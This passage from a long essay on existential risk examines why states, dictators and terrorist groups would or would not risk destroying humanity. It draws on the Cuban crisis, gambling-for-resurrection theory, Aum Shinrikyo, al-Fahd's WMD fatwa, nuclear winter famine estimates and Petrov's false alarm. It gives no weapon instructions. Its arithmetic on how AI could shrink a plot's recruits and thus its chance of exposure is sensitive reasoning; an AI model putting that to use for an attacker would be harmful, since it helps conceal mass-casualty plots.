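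Khrushchev wanted the same cause to win but drew the opposite conclusion. In his reply of 30 October, included with the Castro–Khrushchev letters in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015), he said that a first strike would start a thermonuclear world war. The Soviet Union and its allies would suffer greatly, and Cuba would burn first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote, but to lose as little as possible and make communism triumph later. Here a head of government comes close to making the survival argument himself. He was the one of the two leaders who still had a country to lose, though he had put it at enormous risk by sending the missiles.

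Castro could only urge a nuclear strike, because the Soviets controlled the warheads. The invasion he had set as a condition also never came. By 28 October Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. When an interviewer asked Castro in 2010 whether the letter still seemed logical, he said "it wasn't worth it at all", the Foreign Policy Association reports.

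### Gambling for resurrection

A leader's interests can differ from the country's even when the country's survival is not at stake. Political scientists say that leaders are "gambling for resurrection" when they expect to lose office, or their lives, if they lose a war, and therefore take risks that are not in their country's interest. George Downs and David Rocke developed the idea in a 1994 article, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. In their model, citizens cannot see whether a leader had good reasons for a war, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages leaders from starting foolish wars. But a leader who is already losing has a reason to fight on or escalate, because he will be removed for a small defeat as surely as for a large one.

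Hein Goemans found in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the danger a leader faces after losing a war depends on the type of regime. He used data on interstate wars since 1816 and detailed studies of Britain, France, Germany and Russia in the First World War. Democratic leaders who lose modestly tend to lose only their office. Highly repressive dictators can often crush the opposition after a modest defeat and stay in power, as Saddam Hussein did for twelve years after losing the Gulf War in 1991. Leaders of partly repressive regimes are in the worst position, since even a modest defeat is likely to bring exile, prison or death. Goemans argues that such leaders have little reason to settle, and he found that wars tend to last longer when they are the ones losing.

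Germany in the First World War is his main example. In February 1917 it resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones, as it had done for a time in 1915. The navy had predicted that this would force Britain to make peace within about five months, although it was also likely to bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war in April, Britain held out, and Germany lost.

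This fits the theory, but leaders who believed the navy's forecast might have approved the plan even if they had been personally safe. It is hard to tell a desperate gamble from ordinary overconfidence when we can observe only the decision.

The earlier formula for how much risk an actor will accept, p < 1 − S/W, shows how large the effect could be. When S, the value of declining to gamble, was 0.95 and W was 1, the threshold was 5 percent. If declining means prison or execution, so that S falls to 0.1 while W stays at 1, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

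Real leaders would rarely run anything like that risk. Even a leader with a 90 percent threshold needs at least a 10 percent chance of victory, and most losing leaders have no plan that good. Suppose a desperate offensive has a 5 percent chance of victory, worth 1, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, worth 0. Otherwise it ends in a defeat worth 0.05, because the enemy is now angrier. The offensive is then worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.095. Giving up is worth slightly more, at 0.1, so even this leader should do that.

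A safe way out also reduces the risk a leader will accept. If he can retire abroad and values that at 0.6, he will accept a risk of at most 40 percent. This is an uncomfortable argument for offering tyrants a pleasant exile, and it works only if they believe the offer.

Hitler's demolition order doesn't really fit the model, because wrecking the waterworks could not have won him the war. A leader who wants to punish his people, or to destroy an enemy along with himself, may prefer catastrophe to surrender. If so, he doesn't need a chance of victory to risk catastrophe, and the formula sets no limit on the risk he will take.

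### Who can stop a doomed leader

Leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders, and most of those people expect to outlive the leader's fall. This mattered a great deal in Germany, because demolishing a country's industry takes thousands of people and several weeks, which left many chances for someone to lose an order or hide the explosives. Speer testified that after January 1945 officials would go along with any reasonable measure against official policy if somebody else took responsibility for it. He also heard that military leaders had blocked a plan by Hitler and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, to abandon the Geneva Convention.

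Nuclear weapons leave fewer such points. If a launch order has to pass through three people, each with a one-in-five chance of refusing, it gets through about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The real chance of a refusal is probably lower, because militaries select and train people in those positions to obey.

Subordinates can also obstruct peace. Goebbels, Bormann and others close to Hitler pressed him to intensify the fighting. In Tokyo, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki warned that commanders might not obey an order to surrender, and the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* notes that even an order from the emperor might not have been enough. Some staff officers attempted a coup to keep the war going. Anami sympathized with them but blocked it. If he had joined them, the fighting might have continued against the emperor's wishes.

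Restraint is weakest under personal rule, where the leader has spent years promoting loyalists and removing everyone else. After officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, guards searched even his closest associates for explosives. Speer claimed that in early 1945 he planned to put poison gas into the air intake of Hitler's bunker, but found that Hitler had just had a four-meter chimney built around it. Subordinates have difficulty removing a dictator who takes such precautions, whether or not Speer would have gone through with his plan.

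Some governments allow commanders to fire nuclear weapons without asking first, so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. The leaders then can't stop a launch, and a commander whose troops are about to be overrun has as little to lose as a doomed dictator. Cuba in 1962 may have been such a case. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), some Soviet troops within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay had nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed it within minutes. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Soviet commander on the island, Issa Pliyev, could decide alone whether to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion. A letter in The New York Review of Books disputed this, partly because it would mean Khrushchev had accepted a much higher risk of nuclear war than anyone had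 suspected.

A ruler whose weapons fire without a crew, or whose missiles retaliate automatically, no longer needs the cooperation of people who want to outlive him, even his commanders. Hitler needed mine managers, railwaymen and army engineers to carry out his 1945 order to destroy Germany's infrastructure, and for weeks many of them made excuses not to.

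## Militant movements: why most need a surviving world and some do not

A government can conscript soldiers and tax people who dislike it, but a militant movement has to get most of its recruits, money and hiding places from people who could refuse. It therefore needs people in order to pursue its final aims, and the aims themselves usually require people too, which gives it two reasons not to destroy humanity.

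Torres argued from the aims of militant movements. Nationalists want a country for their people, separatists want a piece of territory and Marxist revolutionaries want a society to reorganize. They want, as Torres put it, "to change the world, not destroy it". The argument is convincing, but these aims only protect against the most extreme outcomes. Supporters restrain a movement at much lower levels of violence, because they can turn against it over a single bombing.

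### Supporters and audiences

The Irish Republican Army killed hundreds of civilians. But it depended on Catholics in Northern Ireland for shelter and on Irish Americans for money, and it often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off. In August 1998 a splinter group, the Real IRA, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. Even many republicans were furious, and within weeks the group had apologized and declared a ceasefire.

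*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of twentieth-century cases, cites four traits that the analyst Jeffrey Simon expected in a group willing to use biological weapons: a vague constituency whose reaction doesn't worry it, a record of attacks with many casualties, some sophistication in weapons or tactics, and a willingness to take risks. The IRA was sophisticated and took risks, but it knew exactly who its constituency was. Carus adds that a contagious disease could infect the group that releases it, as well as people it doesn't want to harm. If the IRA had started an epidemic in London, the disease would soon have reached the group's own supporters in Belfast.

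Al-Qaeda's audience was larger and vaguer, since it claimed to fight for Muslims everywhere, but it still had to win their support. In 1996 Osama bin Laden publicly complained about Saudi inflation, government debt and the falling value of the riyal, which suggests he had not given up on this world.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 appalled many of the people al-Qaeda might have hoped to impress. Wiktorowicz and Kaltner, in *Killing in the Name of Islam*, report that 46 leaders of Islamist movements signed a letter condemning the attacks. Sayyid Imam, himself a militant Islamist, later made a detailed legal case against al-Qaeda's mass killing of Americans. Kamolnick (2013), in *Al Qaeda's Sharia Crisis*, argues that religious arguments of this kind are the best way to discredit al-Qaeda among its most valuable recruits. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, thought the criticism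 serious enough to answer at length.

But al-Qaeda did not give up mass killing. Its audience forced it to justify its attacks, and supporters who accept the justification no longer restrain the group.

### Al-Fahd's ruling on weapons of mass destruction

The best-known jihadist justification for using weapons of mass destruction came in May 2003 from Nasir al-Fahd, a Saudi cleric. According to Jihadica's *Nasir al-Fahd's Ruling on WMD*, he allowed jihadists to use these weapons if they had no other way to repel their enemies.

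One of his two arguments was retaliation. He wrote that Muslims may strike an enemy with whatever the enemy strikes them with, and that since the enemy had killed ten million Muslims directly or indirectly, Muslims could kill ten million in return. Ten million people was about 3 percent of the US population at the time, but less than 0.2 percent of humanity. Jihadica points out that the argument has a gap, because the United States had not used weapons of mass destruction to kill those ten million.

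In his other argument, al-Fahd gave no number of people who could be killed. He cited sayings and deeds of the Prophet that he read as allowing fighters to burn enemy land, to use catapults, which kill indiscriminately, and to kill women and children unintentionally. Answering objections, he held that the risk of killing some Muslims could not delay a necessary jihad. He also held that even if the attack was evil, fighters could do evil to prevent a greater evil, such as letting unbelievers live and spread their unbelief.

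Taken literally, that last reason would justify killing every non-Muslim on Earth. Al-Fahd did not call for this, and he allowed such weapons only as a last resort. But the limit of ten million comes from the argument from retaliation, so a reader more persuaded by the other argument could ignore it.

Other Muslims rejected the ruling on religious grounds. According to one rebuttal on Jihadica, believers may retaliate in kind only by means Islamic law already permits, and the Prophet specifically prohibited killing women and children.

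The ruling does not clearly show that al-Qaeda intended to use such weapons, although the terrorism researcher Anne Stenersen notes that people often cite it as evidence of clear intent. Al-Fahd was a cleric giving permission, not a commander with a plan, and the Saudi authorities jailed him soon afterward. His influence outlasted his arrest, though. *Fatwa by Saudi Sheikh Nasser al-Fahd*, from the Israeli counterterrorism institute ICT, describes a later fatwa of his that a media outlet affiliated with the Islamic State circulated.

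The ruling shows that al-Fahd cared about the survival of Muslims. He treated their deaths as a harm caused by the attack, but the deaths of unbelievers as fair retaliation or even a benefit.

### Groups that expected to outlive everyone else

A movement that wants its own members to survive may not need anyone else to survive. A sect with a few hundred members can imagine vaccinating all of them or fitting them into a bunker. This matters less for states, which could hardly shelter millions of people from a catastrophe that killed everyone abroad.

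Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, is the best-known example. Torres reports that Aum expected Armageddon to be a third world war, which only people with "great karma" and those under the cult's protection would survive. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to start the apocalypse itself and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, the cult looked for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

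Aum's leader, Asahara, wanted to live through a world war and lead the other survivors, and the prospect of surviving was part of what made such a war attractive to him. Torres lists Aum among movements that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", but also thought that anyone who pressed a doomsday button would have to be suicidal, which Asahara wasn't.

The subway attack also had a more ordinary purpose. The judges at Asahara's trial concluded that he had ordered it to disrupt an imminent police raid on the cult. If so, Aum's wish to preserve itself made it more violent in the short run as well.

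R.I.S.E. was a much smaller group with an even more extreme plan. Its members included Allen Schwander, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, both college students in Chicago. According to a case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), Schwander wrote a six-page manifesto arguing that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that the only way to save the environment was to wipe out everyone except a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He planned for eight couples to repopulate the Earth. The local prosecutor, according to Carus, instead described the group as white racists who wanted to found a "new master race". In both accounts, the members expected to survive.

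They planned to put typhoid bacteria in the city's water supply and had begun giving recruits injections against the disease. Two recruits became alarmed and went to the police, who arrested Pera and Schwander two days later, in January 1972.

The plan could not have come close to working, because doctors can treat typhoid with antibiotics and cities chlorinate their water, which kills the bacteria. Even if it had worked, conservation biologists often use 50 breeding adults as a rough minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding even in the short term, and R.I.S.E. planned on 16. The group's descendants might well have died out within a few generations. Pera and Schwander, who meant to kill nearly everyone, would then have caused human extinction by mistake.

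The wish to survive still limits which methods such a group can use. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that people who want to repopulate the Earth would avoid any method that leaves it uninhabitable. But the wish to survive protects everyone else only when the group can't find a way to escape its own weapon.

### How apocalyptic the Islamic State was

Torres classified the Islamic State both as an apocalyptic movement like Aum, which thinks the world must be destroyed to be saved, and as a would-be government that might extend its caliphate across the Earth. To do that, it would have to survive and have people to rule.

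There is good evidence that the group held apocalyptic beliefs. Torres describes a prophecy in which Muslims defeat the "Romans", meaning the West, near the small Syrian town of Dabiq. Part of the victorious army then conquers Istanbul, the Antichrist appears and Jesus descends in Damascus. But the group regarded its leader as the eighth of twelve caliphs before the end, so it expected four more. The prophecy also requires a good deal of conquest before then.

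The group mostly acted like an organization that wanted to rule. From 2014 it collected taxes, ran courts and schools, and sold oil across large parts of Iraq and Syria. The obvious test of its beliefs was Dabiq, a town of little military value that it put effort into holding because of the prophecy. But when Turkish-backed rebels advanced on Dabiq in October 2016, most of the fighters withdrew, and the group's propagandists said the real battle would come later. In early 2019 thousands of its members surrendered at Baghouz, its last piece of territory in Syria.

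On the other hand, it provoked nearly every country that might have left it alone, which led to a war with a coalition it had no hope of beating. This was reckless for a state that wanted to last. But its brutality also helped attract tens of thousands of foreign recruits, and overconfidence explains the recklessness at least as well as a wish for the end of the world does. *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* mentions reports that it was interested in biological weapons. These reports don't settle whether it wanted the world to end, since a group might want such weapons for ordinary conquest.

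The Islamic State seems to have pushed back the date it expected the apocalypse whenever the timing was militarily inconvenient. A small cult with no territory to lose would have had less reason to wait.

### Ideologies that do not need people

The survival argument doesn't apply to people whose aims don't require anyone to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman think a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, because of despair, delusion or some private belief. They are reassured that one person acting alone would find this much harder than a group would. A group usually needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies would lead people to want human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss three of the most plausible.

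"Cathartic utopianism" is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Aum Shinrikyo held a version of it. Most people who believe this wait for the end, and only those who think they must bring it about themselves are dangerous. Many expect a chosen few to survive. Others expect every human body to die while immortal souls live on, so human extinction would not defeat their cause.

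Extreme environmentalists think that nature would be better off without humanity, or at least without civilization. The Gaia Liberation Front calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if he could press a button that would kill millions of people. Killing millions would still leave most of the world's eight billion people alive, but a movement that values only wildlife doesn't need any human survivors.

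The last candidate is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" who would kill everyone painlessly to end all suffering. Smart intended this as an objection to the theory, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it. A movement devoted to reducing suffering would also probably struggle to recruit many people willing to cause so much of it along the way.

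### What it would take to succeed

Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the ways terrorists could destroy humanity or civilization by how strongly the group must want to do so, how capable it must be, and how much depends on circumstances.

A deliberate attempt to destroy humanity requires the strongest motive and extraordinary capability. Of today's weapons, only biological ones seem even plausibly something terrorists could make and use themselves on this scale. Terrorists could never build enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. That would work only in a tense crisis, and only if leaders reacted as the terrorists hoped.

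Terrorists could also sabotage an effort to prevent some other catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an "existential spoiler". For example, a sympathizer inside NASA might disable a mission to deflect an asteroid. This takes far less capability than causing a catastrophe, and the saboteur need not directly harm anyone. But it is dangerous only if an asteroid is already on its way and there is no time for another mission. By contrast, if terrorists bombed a climate summit, governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

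A saboteur may cause a catastrophe without wanting one. For example, radical environmentalists might attack a geoengineering project to cool the planet because they think it damages nature. Terrorists can also raise the danger unintentionally through what Kallenborn and Ackerman call "systemic harm", for instance by provoking governments to overreact.

Overall, they judge the likelihood that terrorism will cause such a catastrophe to be "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. The historical record supports this judgment. Carus researched more than 270 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century and could confirm only 27 that involved terrorists. In almost all of the terrorist cases, the group never possessed or used a biological agent. Aum had many trained people and plenty of money but apparently still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

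But the record is incomplete. The Japanese authorities learned about Aum's biological program only after the cult had collapsed and former members confessed. Groups that tried and failed without hurting anyone may never have been discovered. A record of failures also has limited value when one success would be enough, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note.

### How AI affects the estimate

The 2023 estimate depended heavily on terrorists' lack of expertise, and Kallenborn and Ackerman warned that artificial intelligence might lower the barriers considerably. AI has since improved quickly, and by late 2026 AI agents could carry out long technical projects with little supervision and were contributing to original scientific research. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and easier to use.

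AI mainly changes what a group can do, and it probably doesn't make many people want to end the world. A lack of expertise used to be a serious obstacle. Carus found 36 cases in which the perpetrators had no known scientific or medical training. They obtained a biological agent in only six of these and used one in a single case, in which a prisoner killed a guard by injecting him with HIV-infected blood. An AI system that gives expert advice to anyone who asks could make this less of an obstacle.

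AI could also reduce the number of people a plot needs, which may matter more. Suppose a group like R.I.S.E. has two founders and six recruits, and each recruit has a one-in-four chance of going to the police. The chance that the plot stays secret is 0.75^6, or about 18 percent. If AI does the work of five recruits, only one remains and the chance rises to 75 percent. The founders would also no longer need an ideology that attracts followers, so the private delusions that Kallenborn and Ackerman could largely set aside would become more important.

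Several things make the worst outcome less likely. AI advice can make the physical work easier, but somebody still has to do it. Leading AI companies monitor for misuse and train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, although these safeguards do much less for models that anyone can download and modify. AI can also help public health agencies detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people, because some communities are remote and others would isolate themselves.

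Terrorism is therefore probably still very unlikely to cause human extinction. But Kallenborn and Ackerman's confidence about the "medium term" is less justified now, because it relied on terrorists lacking skills that AI can increasingly supply.

### Ideological fanaticism

A movement may be willing to risk the end of the world without wanting it. Some researchers who study long-term risks worry less about apocalyptic cults than about ideological fanaticism, which they define by absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy regarded as evil, and a willingness to use any amount of violence. They count fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They also fear that a fanatical regime could come to rule the world permanently.

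Most fanatics of this kind wanted their cause to survive and rule, so the survival argument applies to them. But fanaticism makes them more willing to gamble. Someone who is certain that God or history is on their side will underestimate the chance of disaster. They may also value victory far above anything else. If victory (W) is worth 100 times as much to them as what they have now (S), then by the formula p < 1 − S/W they will accept a risk of catastrophe (p) of up to 99 percent.

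Fanaticism also weakens a movement, which limits the damage it can do. It drives away allies, as the Islamic State found, and can drive away scientists. Nazi Germany lost many of its best physicists because they were Jewish, and some of them later helped the United States build the atomic bomb.

Critics of the fanaticism theory reply that conquerors don't need to be fanatics. The Mongols tolerated many religions, yet they killed millions of people, and their neighbors were too weak to stop them. If so, the real danger is one group having far more power than everyone else, and changing people's beliefs would not remove it. The theory's defenders answer that relations between states were relatively peaceful after 1990, even though the United States was far stronger than any rival, so it must matter who holds the power. Both sides have a point, since a fanatical movement can do little without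 an army, and the beliefs of those who control an army affect how they use it.

Another objection is that people who consider themselves reasonable also support atrocities. In 1965–66 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 suspected communists, with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to be defending freedom. Defenders of the theory say that this anti-communism was fanatical. They may be right, but their answer makes the theory hard to test. If an ideology counts as fanatical whenever its followers commit or support mass murder, then fanaticism is behind most mass murders by definition.

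Concern for humanity's survival could also become fanatical. People who are certain that trillions of future lives depend on them could justify almost any violence in the present. They would want humanity to survive more than anyone else does, and might start a war to ensure it.

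## How an attack with limited aims could destroy more than intended

People who want only to win a war or frighten a government can still start a catastrophe that destroys what they were fighting for. Torres wrote that uncertainty about the effects of an attack could make it easy for "non-existential terror to slide into existential error".

An attack with limited aims could destroy more than intended in at least four ways. The attacker may misjudge how much damage its weapons will do. A government may mistake a false alarm for an attack, which is more likely once fighting has begun. A weapon may escape from the people developing or using it. Or the attack itself may do limited damage, but other people's reactions to it may cause more.

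For nuclear war, misjudged scale is the hardest of these to study because nobody has ever seen dozens of cities burn at once. The largest effects might also come months later and thousands of miles from the fighting.

### How burning cities could cause a famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a powerful column of hot air that carries soot upward.

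How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at roughly 10 to 15 kilometers over most of the world, is above the weather, so soot that reaches it can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise further and spread around the globe.

The soot then blocks sunlight, and the land below cools within weeks. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, says temperatures would be lowest two to three years after the war. Rainfall would also decline, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. Scientists call the most severe version of this a nuclear winter. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, simulated 150 million tonnes of soot in the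 upper atmosphere and found that Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, that average was about 5°C lower than today.

Cold kills crops or stops them from ripening. Fishing couldn't replace the lost food, partly because cold and darkness would also reduce fish stocks, as speakers discussed at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

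In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery scientists estimated how many people would starve in six hypothetical nuclear wars. Five are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, with some attacks on China.

| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
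| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the bombs do. If these estimates are right, a military planner who counts only deaths from blast and fire leaves out about nine-tenths or more of the total.

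These estimates depend on pessimistic assumptions about what people would do. The team assumed that international trade in food stops completely, that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. The team also left out some things that would make matters worse, such as fuel and fertilizer shortages.

The harm would fall very unevenly, because cooling does the most damage to farming in places that are already cool. In the war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot, North Korea would lose about 89 percent of its food calories and Russia about 56 percent, although neither had taken part. India would lose almost nothing to the cold, and Pakistan's harvests would actually improve. (These figures leave out the damage from the bombs themselves, which would be terrible in both countries.)

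Torres argues that the fear of a nuclear winter should restrain North Korea's rulers. They do have reason to fear one, but they could lose nearly all their food in a war they had no part in, such as one between India and Pakistan. Those two countries would have much less to fear from the cold than their neighbors to the north, so concern for their own harvests would restrain them less.

### The dispute over soot

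Some researchers doubt that these wars would put so much soot into the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

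They also assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot reached the high atmosphere, and found about as much cooling as the earlier studies had. So the two sides largely agree on what soot would do at that height, and mostly disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) reaches the same conclusion, tracing the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire each group modeled.

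Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the fire the Los Alamos group simulated had too little fuel and too much wind, and that the simulation ended too soon. It also left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into clouds, which would help lift the smoke.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They defended the short running time because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes from early in a fire. They accepted that the effect of condensation needs more research and that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the crowded centers of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

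That last argument is reasonable, but it applies to particular cities. Hiroshima, which was mostly wooden, did have a firestorm. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities burn vary so much that some imply a nuclear winter is impossible and others imply it is guaranteed.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) falls in between. It combined a detailed model of fire plumes with a global climate model and found effects lasting about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies, though with large uncertainties. Four years of poor harvests would still be a disaster, since the world stores less than a year's supply of food.

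Findings also seem to depend on who employs the scientists. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack has little use for a first strike. This is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about how concrete burns. Jehn says the Los Alamos data and code aren't easily available, which makes checking difficult. The university research also has a weakness, because a small number of people did most of it and many of the papers rely on the same climate simulations.

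Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), follows the chain from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, crops and society. Each step adds uncertainty, so uncertainty is greatest about how many people would die. The committee did no modeling itself, left out radioactive fallout, and mostly avoided saying which side was right. It asked for an organized comparison of models, like the comparisons climate scientists already use to study global warming.

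The committee suggested that some earlier studies had assumed wars that were too big. It thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the war in the last row of the table. But a war a tenth of that size could still cause an enormous famine if the soot rises as Robock's group expects.

The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation by the university's scientists, who concluded that even a small nuclear war on that border would affect the whole world for years. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. More climate simulations are useful, but they can't settle the argument about how cities burn.

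A state that wanted to use as many nuclear weapons as it safely could would not know how many that was. It would also have no control over how many its enemy used. If it fired 50 weapons, believing that 50 was a safe number, its enemy might fire 200 back.

### Why billions of deaths might not mean extinction

Many people would survive even the worst case in the table. The team based its estimates on a population of 6.7 billion, of whom 5.3 billion would have no food. About 1.4 billion would still have food, or around a billion if many of those killed directly came from this group.

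Some countries would do much better than others. In the simulations, Australia's wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows, because the country is warm enough to withstand some cooling. New Zealand would also be hit less hard. Both would probably face large numbers of refugees, and would have to manage without imported fuel and medicine. But to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill nearly everyone in every kind of place where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Nuclear war seems unlikely to do that. The scientists who built the nuclear winter models don't claim that it would, and some have said they don't expect it to.

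Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. This estimate includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and it allows for the chance that no nuclear war happens. Nobody can test this estimate, but most researchers who have looked at the question seem to agree that nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction directly.

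Collapse is harder to rule out. A billion survivors spread over several continents would have libraries, tools and people who know how to use them, so they would probably rebuild eventually. But they would struggle to cope with another disaster, such as a pandemic or a war over the remaining farmland. If nuclear war does lead to extinction, it will probably be by leaving humanity too weak to survive a later disaster.

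A nuclear war with limited aims is therefore much more likely to end in a global catastrophe than in an existential one. Even so, the government that started it would be very unlikely to stay in power.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, monitoring the satellite system designed to detect American missile launches. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more over the next few minutes.

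The alarm came when relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were the worst they had been for years. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov was supposed to report what the system showed to his superiors, who would pass it up to the country's leaders. Missiles from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so the leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back.

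Petrov reported a malfunction instead. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, since this would leave almost the whole Soviet arsenal free to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. But he said afterward that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile launches.

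The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be an exaggeration. He couldn't launch anything himself, and if he had reported an attack, somebody above him might have had the same doubts. The radars would also still have shown nothing. We can't know how close the world came to war that night, but the system relied far too much on the judgment of whoever happened to be on duty.

The Soviet government didn't want a war, and it had built the warning system to survive one. An enemy might destroy missiles in fixed silos, so their owner has to fire them quickly or risk losing them. This is why William Perry, a former US defense secretary, wants the United States to give up its land-based long-range missiles. Submarines can hide and wait, so their crews don't need to fire before anyone has checked whether an attack is real.

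A limited war would make false alarms far more dangerous. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In peacetime, the chance of a real attack on a given night might be 1 in 100,000. There would then be about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and an officer who assumes an alarm is false would be right 99 percent of the time.

Now suppose the two countries are already fighting, and the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night rises to 1 in 100. The system is as unreliable as before, but about ten alarms out of eleven are now real. A sensible officer should probably believe an alarm, and will therefore also believe the one in eleven that is false.

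A limited nuclear war would also remove Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning he saw. He thought an all-out war would not start with only five missiles, but an attack that small would be plausible in a war where both sides were using a few nuclear weapons at a time. A state that starts such a war, believing it can keep it small, therefore removes one of the best ways to recognize a false alarm.

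### Accidents with biological weapons

In 1942 the Japanese army deliberately spread disease in the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi, where it was also killing civilians on a huge scale. Some of its own soldiers then entered an area it had attacked, and more than 10,000 of them fell ill, according to a Japanese prisoner whom the Allies questioned in 1944. He said he had seen official figures showing more than 1,700 deaths, and suspected that the army had understated the death toll. The numbers come largely from his account, so they may be wrong.

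In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't admit what the laboratory was doing and blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, finally acknowledged that the military was responsible.

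Both governments wanted to survive, yet both killed some of their own people with weapons meant for others. The deaths in Sverdlovsk happened without any attack. Secrecy makes such accidents more dangerous, because doctors can hardly prepare for a disease when their government denies having the pathogen.

Neither accident came close to threatening humanity. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself, but an outbreak of a contagious disease might not. A state that wants to survive has a good reason to avoid making weapons out of contagious diseases, since they could spread to its own population. The Soviet program worked on smallpox anyway, according to Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, who later moved to the United States.

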